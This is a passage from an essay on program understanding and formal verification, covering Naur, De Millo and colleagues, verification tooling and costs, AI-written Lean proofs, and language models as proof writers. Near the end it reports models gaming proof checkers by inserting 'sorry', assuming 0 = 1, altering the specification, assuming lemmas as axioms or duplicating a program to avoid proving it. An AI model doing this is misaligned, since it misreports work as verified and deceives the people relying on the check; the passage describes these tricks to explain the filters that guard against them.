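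But Hoare also described something close to the argument from understanding. In design reviews, designers had to present their reasons for confidence to colleagues, and he called informal reasoning among people fluent in mathematics "remarkably reliable". He thought errors were much easier to find in reasoning than in code, because each line of reasoning depends in principle on at most two earlier lines, while a line of code can depend on every other line in the system.

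A defender of the first premise can say that nobody really understands a five-million-line program, so such programs are no exception to it. This saves the premise, but the argument then applies to far fewer programs. It covers many small components, as well as algorithms and high-level designs, where *People Don't Write Programs* also accepts it. It does not cover most business systems as wholes, and it covers even less of machine-generated code. When the million lines that Claude added to Bun first ran, nobody had a mental model of them, although the developers' knowledge of the old version may carry over wherever the translation kept its structure.

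### What programmers cannot write down

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers cannot write down everything they understand about their programs. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he said that programmers mainly build a theory, which they carry in their heads, and that the program text is secondary. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory in this sense can do something and also explain it, answer questions about it and argue for it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can relate the program to the activity it supports, justify each of its parts, and see how best to meet a request for a change.

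In one of Naur's examples, the group that wrote a compiler gave another group the program text, full documentation and personal advice so that they could extend the compiler to a slightly larger language. Several of the second group's proposals ignored facilities already in the compiler's structure and would have spoiled that structure with patches. The original group spotted this immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Naur concluded that documents alone cannot restore the theory of a program once the people who had it are gone.

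The argument from understanding can survive this, because a proof requires only a small part of what Naur meant by a theory. People who know the division program well also know that it would be a poor choice for dividing a billion billion by 1, which would take about 30 years at a billion passes per second. They know that long division is the obvious replacement, and perhaps why someone wanted the quotient. To prove that the program divides correctly, they need only state the invariant and the quantity that decreases.

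Naur's view is harder to answer when programmers can tell that a change is wrong but cannot explain why. They may be comparing it with code they have seen before, or imagining how it would run. If such judgements are usually right, colleagues have good reason to trust them, but there is nothing to formalise until someone works out what the programmer was responding to. The second premise is therefore true only of people who can say why the program has the property, and many skilled programmers can't always do that.

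### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) attacked program verification by describing how mathematicians come to believe theorems. A mathematician who has found a proof tells colleagues about it, sketches it on a blackboard, circulates a draft and submits it to a journal. Readers put the proof in their own terms, generalise it, and use the theorem elsewhere. Confidence in the theorem grows through this process, and other mathematicians find most of the errors. For example, Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

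De Millo and colleagues described formal verifications of programs as long, shallow chains of substitutions that no one would read voluntarily. They argued that people can therefore only believe a verification blindly or not believe it at all. They also thought verifiers were wrong to compare a program to a theorem and its verification to a proof. In their own analogy, the specification is the theorem and the program is the proof, so verification corresponds to the complete formal derivation that mathematicians assume exists but never write.

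This is compatible with the claim that any sound informal argument can be formalised. De Millo and colleagues granted that Bertrand Russell had shown how to reduce ordinary proofs to formal deductions. They objected that hardly anyone could do it in practice, and that the result would be of little use. They cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take two thousand pages, even with set theory and elementary analysis assumed.

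The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human-written original. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), it is probably very large for theorems in theoretical computer science, which would explain why so few of them exist in Lean. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn says that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes days or even weeks, even when the system already contains all the necessary concepts. Those times are for work by people, and language models have since greatly changed how much work formalisation takes.

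The main reply to De Millo and colleagues is that a verification serves a different purpose from a mathematician's proof. They quoted Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof "makes us wiser". Proving a verification condition such as "if r ≥ y, then r − y ≥ 0" makes nobody wiser, but it doesn't have to, because the program's user wants assurance that no case has been missed. People miss cases when the work is long and dull, whereas a proof assistant's kernel applies the same checks to every step, however many shallow steps there are.

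De Millo and colleagues anticipated an automatic verifier and objected to it. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines and gets back a 20,000-line verification with the message "VERIFIED". They wrote that the programmer would know that the program is formally correct, but not whether it is dependable or safe. This is a fair warning about incomplete specifications. James Fetzer later raised the separate objection that no proof about a text can guarantee what a physical machine does. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that the message would never be "VERIFIED" for real programs. That prediction was wrong, as the verified compiler and operating system kernel show.

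Their argument about change has held up better. Production software changes daily, and they saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original, even if only one line differed. In small cases it is easier, because part of the original proof still holds. Replacing r ≥ y with r > y in the division program leaves two of its three verification conditions true, and a tool can identify the one that fails, which is the claim that r < y when the loop ends. In a large system, however, a new requirement can alter the specification and many invariants together, so much more of the proof has to change.

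The third premise also depends on what "sound" means. If an argument is sound only when it has no gaps, the premise is close to true by definition. In practice, people find gaps late. Anthropic recounts how Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and how a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap two months into the checking. Repairing it took about a year. Until then, many experts had an argument that convinced them, but nobody could have formalised it as it stood.

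### Four hard cases

Some programs seem to be well understood even though they have no proof. One is Michael Rabin's randomised test for prime numbers, which De Millo and colleagues mention to illustrate the view that proofs might establish theorems only with some probability.

To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2^s·d, where d is odd, and picks a random number a between 1 and n − 1. It then computes a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on up to a^(2^(s−1)·d), keeping only the remainder after division by n. If n is prime, either a^d leaves remainder 1 or one of these powers leaves n − 1. A composite number can pass too, but for at most a quarter of the possible choices of a. For example, 221 = 13·17 passes for only 6 of the 220 choices. One of them is 174, because 174^55 leaves 47 and 174^110 leaves 220. The chance that a composite number passes k independent rounds is at most 1 in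 4^k, or less than 1 in 10^30 for 50 rounds.

People who understand this test have a proof, but its conclusion is about probability. It shows that for every composite input, the program mistakes the number for a prime with probability at most 1/4^k. This theorem is as certain as any other, though the result of a single run is uncertain. The proof also assumes that the choices are random, so it doesn't apply to a program that always picks 174, which would call 221 prime every time.

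With encryption, the proof depends on an unproved assumption. In Rabin's 1979 scheme, the receiver announces a number n, the product of two large secret primes. The sender squares the message and transmits the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows the primes can find the square roots of this remainder, usually four, and pick out the message. It is easy to prove that the message is always one of these roots.

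An eavesdropper who could find the roots quickly could also factor n quickly. Given a program that finds roots, the eavesdropper can pick a number r, square it, give the program the remainder after division by n, and receive some root s. About half the time, s is neither r nor n − r, and then r − s is divisible by exactly one of the secret primes. For example, with n = 77 and r = 9, the square is 81, which leaves remainder 4. If the program returns 2, the difference is 7, and 77 = 7·11.

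This is a proof that the encryption is secure if factoring is hard. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. People believe factoring is hard for ordinary computers because many capable people have looked for a fast method and not found one, though a fast method is known for large enough quantum computers. A cryptographer's confidence therefore rests partly on deduction, which someone can formalise, and partly on experience.

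A SAT solver looks for values of true-or-false variables that make a formula true, and SMT solvers usually contain one. Engineers understand why a solver's answers are right, and can prove it, because each step follows logically from earlier ones. They have a weaker grasp of why solvers are usually fast. Every known method takes exponentially long on some formulas, yet solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with very many variables. A standard solver can fail to finish in a reasonable time on a much smaller formula stating that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with one pigeon to a hole. The usual explanation is that industrial formulas have helpful structure, but no theorem describes that structure well enough to predict how long the next formula will take. Some researchers hope to make such loose reasons precise, as heuristic explanations.

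De Millo and colleagues overlooked this distinction in one of their examples. The Reverse Cuthill-McKee algorithm reorders the rows and columns of a large matrix of mostly zeros so that later calculations take less work. For years engineers knew from tests that it worked better than the original Cuthill-McKee algorithm, but had no proof. De Millo and colleagues claimed that every program containing it was therefore unverifiable. But reordering a system of equations does not change its solution, apart from rounding errors. A programmer could have proved that such a program solves the equations correctly before anyone could prove that it did so with less work. De Millo and colleagues also mention numerical algorithms that help to build aeroplanes and drill oil wells but work "for no reason that anyone knows". Nobody understands these algorithms in the sense that the argument requires, so they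 are not counterexamples either.

The last hard case is a program whose purpose nobody ever stated. De Millo and colleagues give the example of the French National Railroad's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Suppose a clerk's office has added rules to such a program for decades. A developer may understand every line and predict any employee's pay, even though no separate document specifies what the pay ought to be. The developer can still prove that the program always finishes, or that it never pays a negative amount. To prove it correct, someone would first have to decide what counts as correct. Using the code itself as the specification would prove only that the program does what it does. De Millo and colleagues add that even a written specification loses some of its value as a check if people keep adjusting it to match the program.

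### Proofs that nobody has read

A proof may not always bring understanding either, and two proofs that Claude wrote in 2026 help to test whether it does. One proves Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. According to Anthropic, which was reporting on its own model, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. People gave mathematical guidance only through occasional instructions about which result to work on next.

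The Lean version has 13 million lines, or about 100,000 for each of the 129 pages in Wiles's published proof. That ratio overstates how much length formalising adds, because the agents also had to supply a large amount of earlier mathematics that Wiles could cite. Nobody is likely to read the whole Lean version, but people already understood why the theorem is true, since Claude followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified account of Wiles's argument. The project is thus good evidence for the third premise, because experts had judged a very long informal argument to be sound and a machine was then able to formalise it.

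With the Riemann hypothesis, the formal proof came first, and Alpöge released its 17 million lines of Lean without a written version. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His announcement mentioned a draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

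The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the files, and several independent checkers had accepted the result. Two tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had already examined the wording. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes separate checks at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors.

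Human understanding has improved quickly since then but is still incomplete. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein's 265-page explanation, still a draft, depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but omits one of the arithmetic bounds it needs. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, written largely by AI systems, which no independent person has fully reviewed. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Siniša Slijepčević, who led another such translation in Zagreb, says that a professional mathematician could now check the whole proof but would probably need several years.

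In early December 2026, the proof had passed every machine check and nobody had documented a serious error in it, but no person had checked it from beginning to end. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026) quotes the Clay Institute's president as saying that the prize rules date from before AI. It also reports the view of the Fields Medalist James Maynard that no human yet fully understands the proof.

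Many mathematicians accepted the theorem within days without reading the proof, because they had examined the statement, repeated the computation and compared the results of different checkers. That was also a social process, like the one De Millo and colleagues described, but it dealt with the statement and the tools instead of the individual steps. But De Millo and colleagues would have predicted the rush to shorten and explain the proof. Mathematicians want a proof to explain why a theorem is true as well as make them certain of it, and the Lean files did not provide that explanation. Slijepčević is still looking for a simpler proof that shows why the hypothesis is true.

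The Riemann proof also affects Miller's fast test for primes, a program whose proof of correctness assumed a generalised form of the hypothesis. Alpöge's files prove the form the test needs, so if they are right, the program now has an unconditional proof of correctness. Programmers understood the test for fifty years without such a proof, and the new proof has not improved their understanding of it.

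Someone who only uses a program may need to understand only its specification. A user of the division program has to understand its precondition and postcondition, but can leave the invariant to the kernel. However, specifications can be long. The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement that number theorists know well, whereas the specifications of real systems, as De Millo and colleagues pointed out, are often about as large as the systems themselves. Even if nobody had to read the proof of a payroll system, people would still have to read its long specification.

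### The version of the thesis that survives

The original thesis, that every program people understand has a proof, is too strong. A defensible version is that if someone can argue deductively, from stated assumptions, that a program has a stated property on every input, then that property can be formally proved from those assumptions. The property may be weaker than the one people hoped for, such as a small probability of error, and the assumptions may include an unproved one, such as the hardness of factoring. This version doesn't cover knowledge that comes only from long use, or a skill that the programmer cannot explain. The proof may also be long or hard to produce.

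This version of the thesis helps with machine-generated code only where someone has an argument to offer. It gives no reason to expect a proof for code that nobody has understood, although the Riemann hypothesis shows that a proof can come before the understanding. Engineers who inherit a translation like Bun's could ask for arguments about particular properties, for instance that a given routine never releases the same block of memory twice. If a person or a model can supply such an argument, someone can try to formalise it. If the attempt fails, the failing step may reveal a bug or an unstated assumption, such as y > 0 in Ben's explanation of the division program.

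## What could be automated before language models, and at what cost

An informal argument still has to be turned into a proof that a machine can check. Long before language models wrote proofs, tools could automate most of the small steps involved.

### From an annotated program to formulas

A verifier such as Dafny works backwards through the annotated program, using a notion that Dijkstra introduced in 1975. The weakest precondition of a command C for a postcondition Q, written wp(C, Q), is true of exactly those starting states from which C is certain to finish with Q true. It is the weakest because every other condition that guarantees Q implies it. Three rules are enough for simple programs without loops:

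- wp(v := e, Q) is Q with e in place of v, as in Hoare's assignment rule.
- wp(C; D, Q) is wp(C, wp(D, Q)), so the verifier deals with the last command first.
- wp(if B then C else D, Q) requires wp(C, Q) when B is true and wp(D, Q) when B is false.

In the division program, the loop body must leave the invariant true, so the invariant serves as Q:

```
wp(q := q + 1,  x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0)
    is  x = (q + 1)·y + r and r ≥ 0

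wp(r := r − y,  x = (q + 1)·y + r and r ≥ 0)
    is  x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0
```

The last line simplifies to x = q·y + r and r ≥ y. The equation is part of the invariant and r ≥ y is the loop condition, so the weakest precondition holds at the start of every pass.

The termination condition, r − y < r, holds only if y > 0, which neither the invariant nor the loop condition includes. The verifier can get this fact from the program's precondition if it detects that the loop never changes y. Otherwise the programmer has to add y > 0 to the invariant.

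These rules do not cover a whole loop, so the verifier relies on the loop's invariant and produces the same three verification conditions as the proof by hand.

### What the solver can decide

The verifier then gives the SMT solver the opposite of each verification condition and asks whether any values make it true. If none do, the condition holds for all values. For one pass of the division loop, the solver looks for numbers that satisfy

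x = q·y + r, r ≥ 0, r ≥ y, and either x ≠ (q + 1)·y + (r − y) or r − y < 0.

One part of the solver handles "and", "or" and "not", while specialised procedures handle numbers, arrays and other data. If the solver first tries r − y < 0, its arithmetic procedure finds that this contradicts r ≥ y. The solver then tries the other alternative, multiplies out the right-hand side to get q·y + r, and finds a contradiction with x = q·y + r. No alternatives remain, so the verification condition is true. If the condition were false, the solver could return values that make it false, which often point to the bug.

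Linear arithmetic allows addition, subtraction, comparisons and multiplication by fixed numbers, as in 3·r ≤ x + 7. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that an algorithm can decide every statement of this kind about whole numbers, including statements with "for every" and "there is". The algorithm's running time can grow enormously in the worst case, but the formulas that come from programs are usually much easier to decide.

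The product q·y in the invariant is not linear, because both q and y are variables. No algorithm can decide all statements with such products. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, completing the work of several others, showed that no algorithm can even decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

The division program's verification conditions are still easy, because a solver can treat q·y as a single unknown, p. The claim about the equation then becomes "if x = p + r, then x = p + y + (r − y)", which is linear.

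This trick fails on the slightly harder claim that the quotient is unique. Suppose q·y + r = q′·y + r′, where both remainders are at least 0 and less than y. If the solver treats q·y and q′·y as unrelated unknowns, it cannot prove that q = q′, because nothing connects the products with their factors. The proof needs the fact that if a ≥ 1 and b > 0, then a·b ≥ b. Some solvers would derive this automatically, but with others the programmer has to state it as a lemma, an auxiliary theorem that the main proof can use.

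### Finding the invariant

Finding the invariant was harder to automate than checking it. Programmers have rules of thumb for finding one. One is to drop part of the postcondition. Dropping r < y from the division program's postcondition leaves x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0, which is the invariant. Another is to replace a fixed quantity with a variable. If a program computes s = n·a by repeatedly adding a and counts the additions in i, a suitable invariant is s = i·a and i ≤ n. A tool can try many such guesses and use the solver to reject the bad ones, but the right invariant may not be among the guesses.

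Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, computes invariants without guessing. It runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of individual values. The simplest description is an interval for each variable. Suppose y is 5 and x is somewhere between 0 and 100:

1. Before the loop, r is between 0 and 100.
2. A pass begins only if r ≥ 5, so r is then between 5 and 100. Subtracting 5 puts it between 0 and 95.
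3. This adds nothing to the range from 0 to 100, so that range is an invariant.
4. The loop ends only when r < 5, so the final r is between 0 and 4.

The interval for q grows with every pass, first to [0, 1], then to [0, 2], and so on. To make sure it finishes, the analysis eventually drops the upper bound and keeps only q ≥ 0.

If y can be any positive number, intervals are too imprecise, because knowing that r and y are both at least 1 does not determine whether r − y is negative. An analysis that tracks linear inequalities between variables is more precise because it records that r ≥ y at the start of a pass. It can derive r ≥ 0, r ≤ x and even q + r ≤ x without a programmer's help. If another program used r as an index into an array with y entries, numbered from 0, these bounds would prove that the index is always valid.

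The analysis still misses x = q·y + r, which is not linear. Its bounds on r would also hold for a program that returned 0 for both quotient and remainder. In the 2000s, researchers used computer algebra to find such polynomial equations automatically for loops that only do simple arithmetic. Loops that rearrange lists or update a kernel's tables need very different invariants, which those methods don't find.

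Bounded model checking avoids invariants. The tool replaces the loop with up to k copies of its body and uses a solver to check whether any input lets the loop finish within k passes and violates the postcondition. After three passes of the division loop, q is 3 and r is x − 3·y, so the equation to check is x = 3·y + (x − 3·y). Since q is a fixed number, the formula is linear. With k = 3, the check proves that the program is correct for every x and y, however large, whose quotient is at most 3. It covers 17 divided by 5 but not 20 divided by 5, whose quotient is 4. If x and y are at most 255, the loop never needs more than 255 passes, so k = 255 gives a complete proof for that range. With 64-bit numbers, the loop can need more than 10^19 passes, and no tool can make that many copies.

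### Proofs that stop working

Even a finished proof could stop working while the program remained correct, a problem researchers call instability. A solver makes many choices as it searches, and some depend on details that have no logical meaning. *Sundance* (2026), which presents a small new solver for program verification, gives the example of a proof that fails because a variable was renamed.

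A common cause is the large number of "for every" statements in verification conditions. To use the lemma that a·b ≥ b whenever a ≥ 1 and b > 0, a solver has to choose values for a and b. In the proof that the quotient is unique, a = q − q′ and b = y is a useful choice when q is the larger quotient, but there are infinitely many others. As *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) explains, a solver fails to find a proof if it tries too few choices and runs out of time if it tries too many. Its success can also depend on the order in which it explores the branches of a proof. A change to the widely used solver Z3 reduced one kind of instability by 94% on the least stable part of a standard benchmark, but *Sundance*, which appeared two months later, still calls instability a major challenge.

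Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured the effect of changing only the order of the statements in a query. They classed a query as unstable if its running times varied by at least as much as their average, or if only some of the orderings finished within twenty minutes. For Z3, 8% of randomly chosen queries from bounded model checking were unstable, rising to 29% among queries chosen because at least one of two solvers had timed out on them. These rates may not apply to annotated programs like the division program, which the study did not examine separately. But even a low rate would cause trouble in a large project. If an edit breaks 1% of a thousand proofs, someone has to repair ten proofs of code that may be correct.

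A new solver version can break a proof, just as an edit can. Ochem (2026) is chief product officer at AdaCore, which makes tools for the verifiable programming language SPARK. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, he describes some code for moving blocks of memory securely that he had proved seven years earlier. The code had not changed and he still considered it correct, but the latest prover used different heuristics and could no longer prove it. He knew he could repair the proof by rerunning the failed checks with longer time limits and adding or adjusting assertions to guide the prover. He estimated that this would take several days and kept putting it off, until an AI agent did it in about an hour.

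Lean's developers said in a 2026 talk that the automated solver Z3 had been too brittle for verifying whole programs because minor edits broke the proofs. Leonardo de Moura, who also created Z3, started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proving with proofs that people guide. A proof assistant such as Lean records the steps of a proof, so success depends less on a solver's search, but until recently people had to write most of those steps.

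### What seL4 and CompCert cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, reduced to as little code as possible. In 2009 its developers completed a proof in Isabelle that its C code meets its specification. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a more detailed one with data structures and algorithms, and the C code. They proved that every step of the C code corresponds to a step in the detailed specification, and that every step there corresponds to one in the abstract specification.

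CompCert is a compiler from C to machine code. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes the Coq proof that a compiled program behaves as its source code prescribes. Coq could prove linear arithmetic statements automatically, but people wrote most of the proof steps by hand.

| | seL4 in 2009 | CompCert in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | about 7,500 lines of C | about 5,900 lines of Coq |
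| Hand-written proof | 165,000 lines | about 32,000 lines |
| Work | 11 person-years, plus 9 on reusable tools and libraries | about 3 person-years, including the compiler |

The seL4 proof took 11 person-years, five times as much work as designing and writing the kernel, which took 2.2. The often-quoted figures of 200,000 lines and 20 person-years also include automatically generated proofs and the reusable tools.

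Most of that work concerned invariants. The division program needs only one, whereas the seL4 proof has more than 150, and every kernel operation has to preserve them. One of these invariants is that any reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Invariants took about 80% of the effort in the proof that linked the two specifications.

Leroy saved work on CompCert by leaving one difficult algorithm unproved. A compiler has to fit many temporary values into a few processor registers, and two values that are needed at the same time must not share a register. CompCert uses unverified code to find an assignment, and a small verified program then checks it. If the check fails, compilation stops. In the same way, someone could leave a routine that divides x by y unproved and check that each quotient q and remainder r satisfy q·y + r = x.

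### Keeping the proofs up to date

The seL4 developers also recorded how much work it took to change the kernel. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to design and code, then one and a half to two person-years to prove. A new kind of single-use permission changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, because it violated properties the existing proof relied on. This confirms De Millo and colleagues' warning that a small change to a program can require a great deal of new proof.

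The proofs have grown along with the kernel. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, puts them at well over a million lines in *seL4* (2026). Much of this is new, including proofs about security, the compiled binary code and further processor families. Andronick writes in *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target* (2019) that there is no single "seL4 proof", only many proofs about different versions. In July, the seL4 Foundation announced in *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) that the real-time version now has a proof of correctness for one 64-bit processor family, while the proof for another was still under way. A developer on the seL4 mailing list called predicting the cost of a new proof "a bit of a black art".

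CompCert has grown too. Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) reports that it had reached 50,000 lines and 4 person-years of work. It produced code for one processor family in 2009, and its website now lists four.

### Why proof grew faster than code

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* that proof length grows roughly with the square of the length of the statement being proved. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, they studied 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and a public archive of Isabelle proofs.

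Invariants are a likely reason that proof effort grows faster than the size of the system. If a system has 10 operations and 10 invariants, someone has to prove that each operation preserves each invariant, which makes 100 pairs to check. With 20 of each, there are 400 pairs. Splitting the larger system into two independent halves would reduce this to 200, but Heiser argues that seL4 cannot be split this way because almost everything in it is connected.

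The study measured individual lemmas rather than whole systems, so it doesn't establish that the effort for a whole project grows at the same rate. But it helps explain why code size is a poor guide to verification effort. Proving only that the division program's remainder is between 0 and y − 1 requires the invariant r ≥ 0 and linear arithmetic. Also proving that x = q·y + r requires a stronger invariant and reasoning about products, although the code is the same.

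Solvers reduced the amount of proof people had to write. Heiser's microkerneldude blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) compares several verified systems, including Ironclad, which was written in Dafny and has 33,000 lines of proof for 7,000 lines of code. His rough curves suggest that solver-based projects need about a fifth as much proof for a specification of the same size, though he does not claim the curves are predictive. He also doubts that such tools will soon be able to verify a system as complex as seL4.

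This effort was acceptable where the same code served many users, mistakes had very serious consequences and the specification changed slowly. Every program on a machine depends on the kernel, and a compiler bug can make a compiled program violate properties that were proved about its source code. The definitions of the programming languages supply much of a compiler's specification. Cryptographic routines are short, have precise mathematical definitions and often contain only loops that run a fixed number of times.

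Verification could be cheap by the standards of high-assurance software. An industry rule of thumb put one demanding kind of security certification at $10,000 per line, which would come to $87 million for seL4. Heiser considers the effort of verifying the kernel no greater than for other high-assurance software, but justified only for something as reusable as a kernel. The same effort would have been much harder to justify for a payroll system, which has one customer and rules that keep changing.

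Proving that the million lines Claude added to Bun were correct would have taken about 1,500 person-years at seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 7,500 lines, or almost 200,000 if the effort grew with the square of the code size. These are crude extrapolations, and most projects would settle for proving weaker properties than seL4's, but no software company could have paid for anything close to either figure.

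### What people still had to supply

Before language models, people had to write the specification, find most of the invariants, state the lemmas a solver could not find and repair proofs that stopped working. The specification was a small part of the effort for seL4, since the abstract version took only about four person-months. But proving that the detailed specification agreed with the abstract one led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one, about half of them because of bugs in the design or the algorithms.

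A tool can check a proposed invariant, lemma or repair, but no comparable check exists for a wrong specification. As Heiser points out, nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal.

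## Language models as writers of proofs

An invariant, a lemma or a repair is equally good whether an expert, a language model or a random generator proposed it, because a tool checks it afterwards. Langley (2026) bases his hopes for language models on this in *We have proof automation now*. He argues that once the statement is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents, so people can leave the writing to a model. He acknowledges that someone has to adapt proofs when the code changes, and that a very complicated proof can use up the checker's memory.

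### Proposing, checking and repairing

Some early tools used a model to supply one missing piece at a time. Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues, in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, studied models as a source of loop invariants, which a tool can check without examining the rest of the program. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes dafny-annotator, which combines a model with a search procedure to add invariants, assertions and decreasing quantities to a program. Baldur, described in Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024), went further by generating whole Isabelle proofs and sending the prover's errors back to the model. Together with another tool, Thor, it succeeded in nearly 66% of cases.

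Vericoding means having a language model write code together with a machine-checked proof, starting from a formal specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, used this loop:

1. The model receives a specification, with gaps where the code and the proof belong, and fills in the gaps.
2. A filter looks for known tricks that get round the checker.
3. Dafny, Verus or Lean checks the completed file. If the file passes both tests, the model has solved the task.
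4. Otherwise the model receives the error messages and writes a new version.
5. The loop stops after a fixed number of attempts.

Suppose a model receives the specification of the division program, writes the usual loop and proposes r ≥ 0 as its invariant. The verifier confirms that r ≥ 0 is true at the start and stays true, but reports that it cannot prove x = q·y + r at the end. If the model adds that equation to the invariant, all three verification conditions hold.

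If the model had wrongly proposed x = q·y, the verifier would have rejected it, since q is 0 before the first pass and x may be 17. A bad guess therefore wastes time but cannot make a faulty program look correct. For this reason, Kleppmann considers writing proof scripts one of the best applications of language models.

The checker also makes it worthwhile to use a model that is usually wrong. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5% and 50 attempts, this is about 92%. Without a checker, someone would have to pick out the few good answers among the fifty. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may repeat its mistake or use the error message to correct it, but making more attempts still generally raises the chance of success.

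The wasted time can add up, though. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude's agents produced about six billion tokens (fragments of text) on that project, or roughly 460 for each of the proof's 13 million lines. A line of Lean seldom needs more than a few dozen tokens, so most of what the agents wrote was probably reasoning and failed attempts.

Agents work on proofs differently from people. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes an experiment at the software company Tweag in which an agent wrote a small SAT solver in Rocq and proved it correct. The agent would guess an entire proof before running the checker, usually find that it was far from right, and then change it bit by bit. Spiwack was most impressed that the agent could make repairs outside the proof that had failed. When a proof failed because a lemma was missing from another file, the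 agent added it, whereas older automation reports the error and leaves the rest to the user.

A model can also get a file accepted without proving anything. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Verus has a command that makes it assume a statement without proof. If a model put the assumption 0 = 1 at the start of the division program, the verifier could prove any postcondition, because everything follows from a contradiction. Bursuc and colleagues wrote their filter partly because they had seen models cheat during the experiments. Spiwack's agent altered his specification and assumed lemmas as axioms, and once duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. Whoever runs the loop must therefore check that the final file still contains the original specification and no unproved assumptions.

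### Training on the checker's verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training adjusts its weights so that successful attempts become more likely. A proof checker can decide which attempts succeeded. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that AI systems learned through this kind of trial and error to write better Lean and eventually to prove results that leading mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

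In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt scores 1 if the proof checker accepts it and 0 if not. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to the difference between its score and the group's average. Suppose Lean accepts two of eight attempts. The average is 0.25, so the difference is +0.75 for each accepted attempt and −0.25 for each rejected one. If Lean accepts all eight or rejects all eight, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

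A checker's verdict has advantages over other training signals because nobody has to grade the answers and an argument that merely sounds convincing earns no reward. Tests are a weaker signal, since a program with hard-coded answers can pass all of them. But a checker only checks the program against its specification, so if the specification leaves out a requirement, training will reward programs that ignore it. Training would also reward any trick that the filter misses.

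Models have had few specifications to train on. Bursuc and colleagues count more than 100,000 theorems in the benchmarks for mathematical proof, whereas the largest earlier benchmarks for verified code had fewer than 1,000 problems. One response is to have the model produce more examples itself. AlphaVerus, which they cite, repeatedly translates programs from Dafny to Verus and uses the verifier's feedback to improve. Metz also argues that training is harder for software than for mathematics because the rules of mathematics have been settled for centuries, while someone must first write down how each application should behave.

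### Why benchmark scores differ so much

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications from existing benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, partly by having models translate them between Dafny, Verus and Lean. After removing files that failed their checks, they ran the experiments on 10,868. One task is to write a function that adds two numbers given as lists of binary digits. The specification defines which number a list represents and requires the result to represent the sum of the two inputs. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten per task in a difficult set about very large integers. The models had no special training for the benchmark, and adding plain-language descriptions of the tasks did not improve the results significantly.

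Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, start one step earlier, with a problem in ordinary language. Their 1,006 problems come from LeetCode and Codeforces, two websites for programming exercises and contests, and the solutions are in Rust with proofs in Verus. They tested ten models on writing the specification, the code and the proof separately, and then on writing all three. GPT-5.5 did best:

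| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Vericoding: code and proof from a specification in Dafny | 82% |
| Vericoding: the same in Verus | 44% |
| Vericoding: the same in Lean | 27% |
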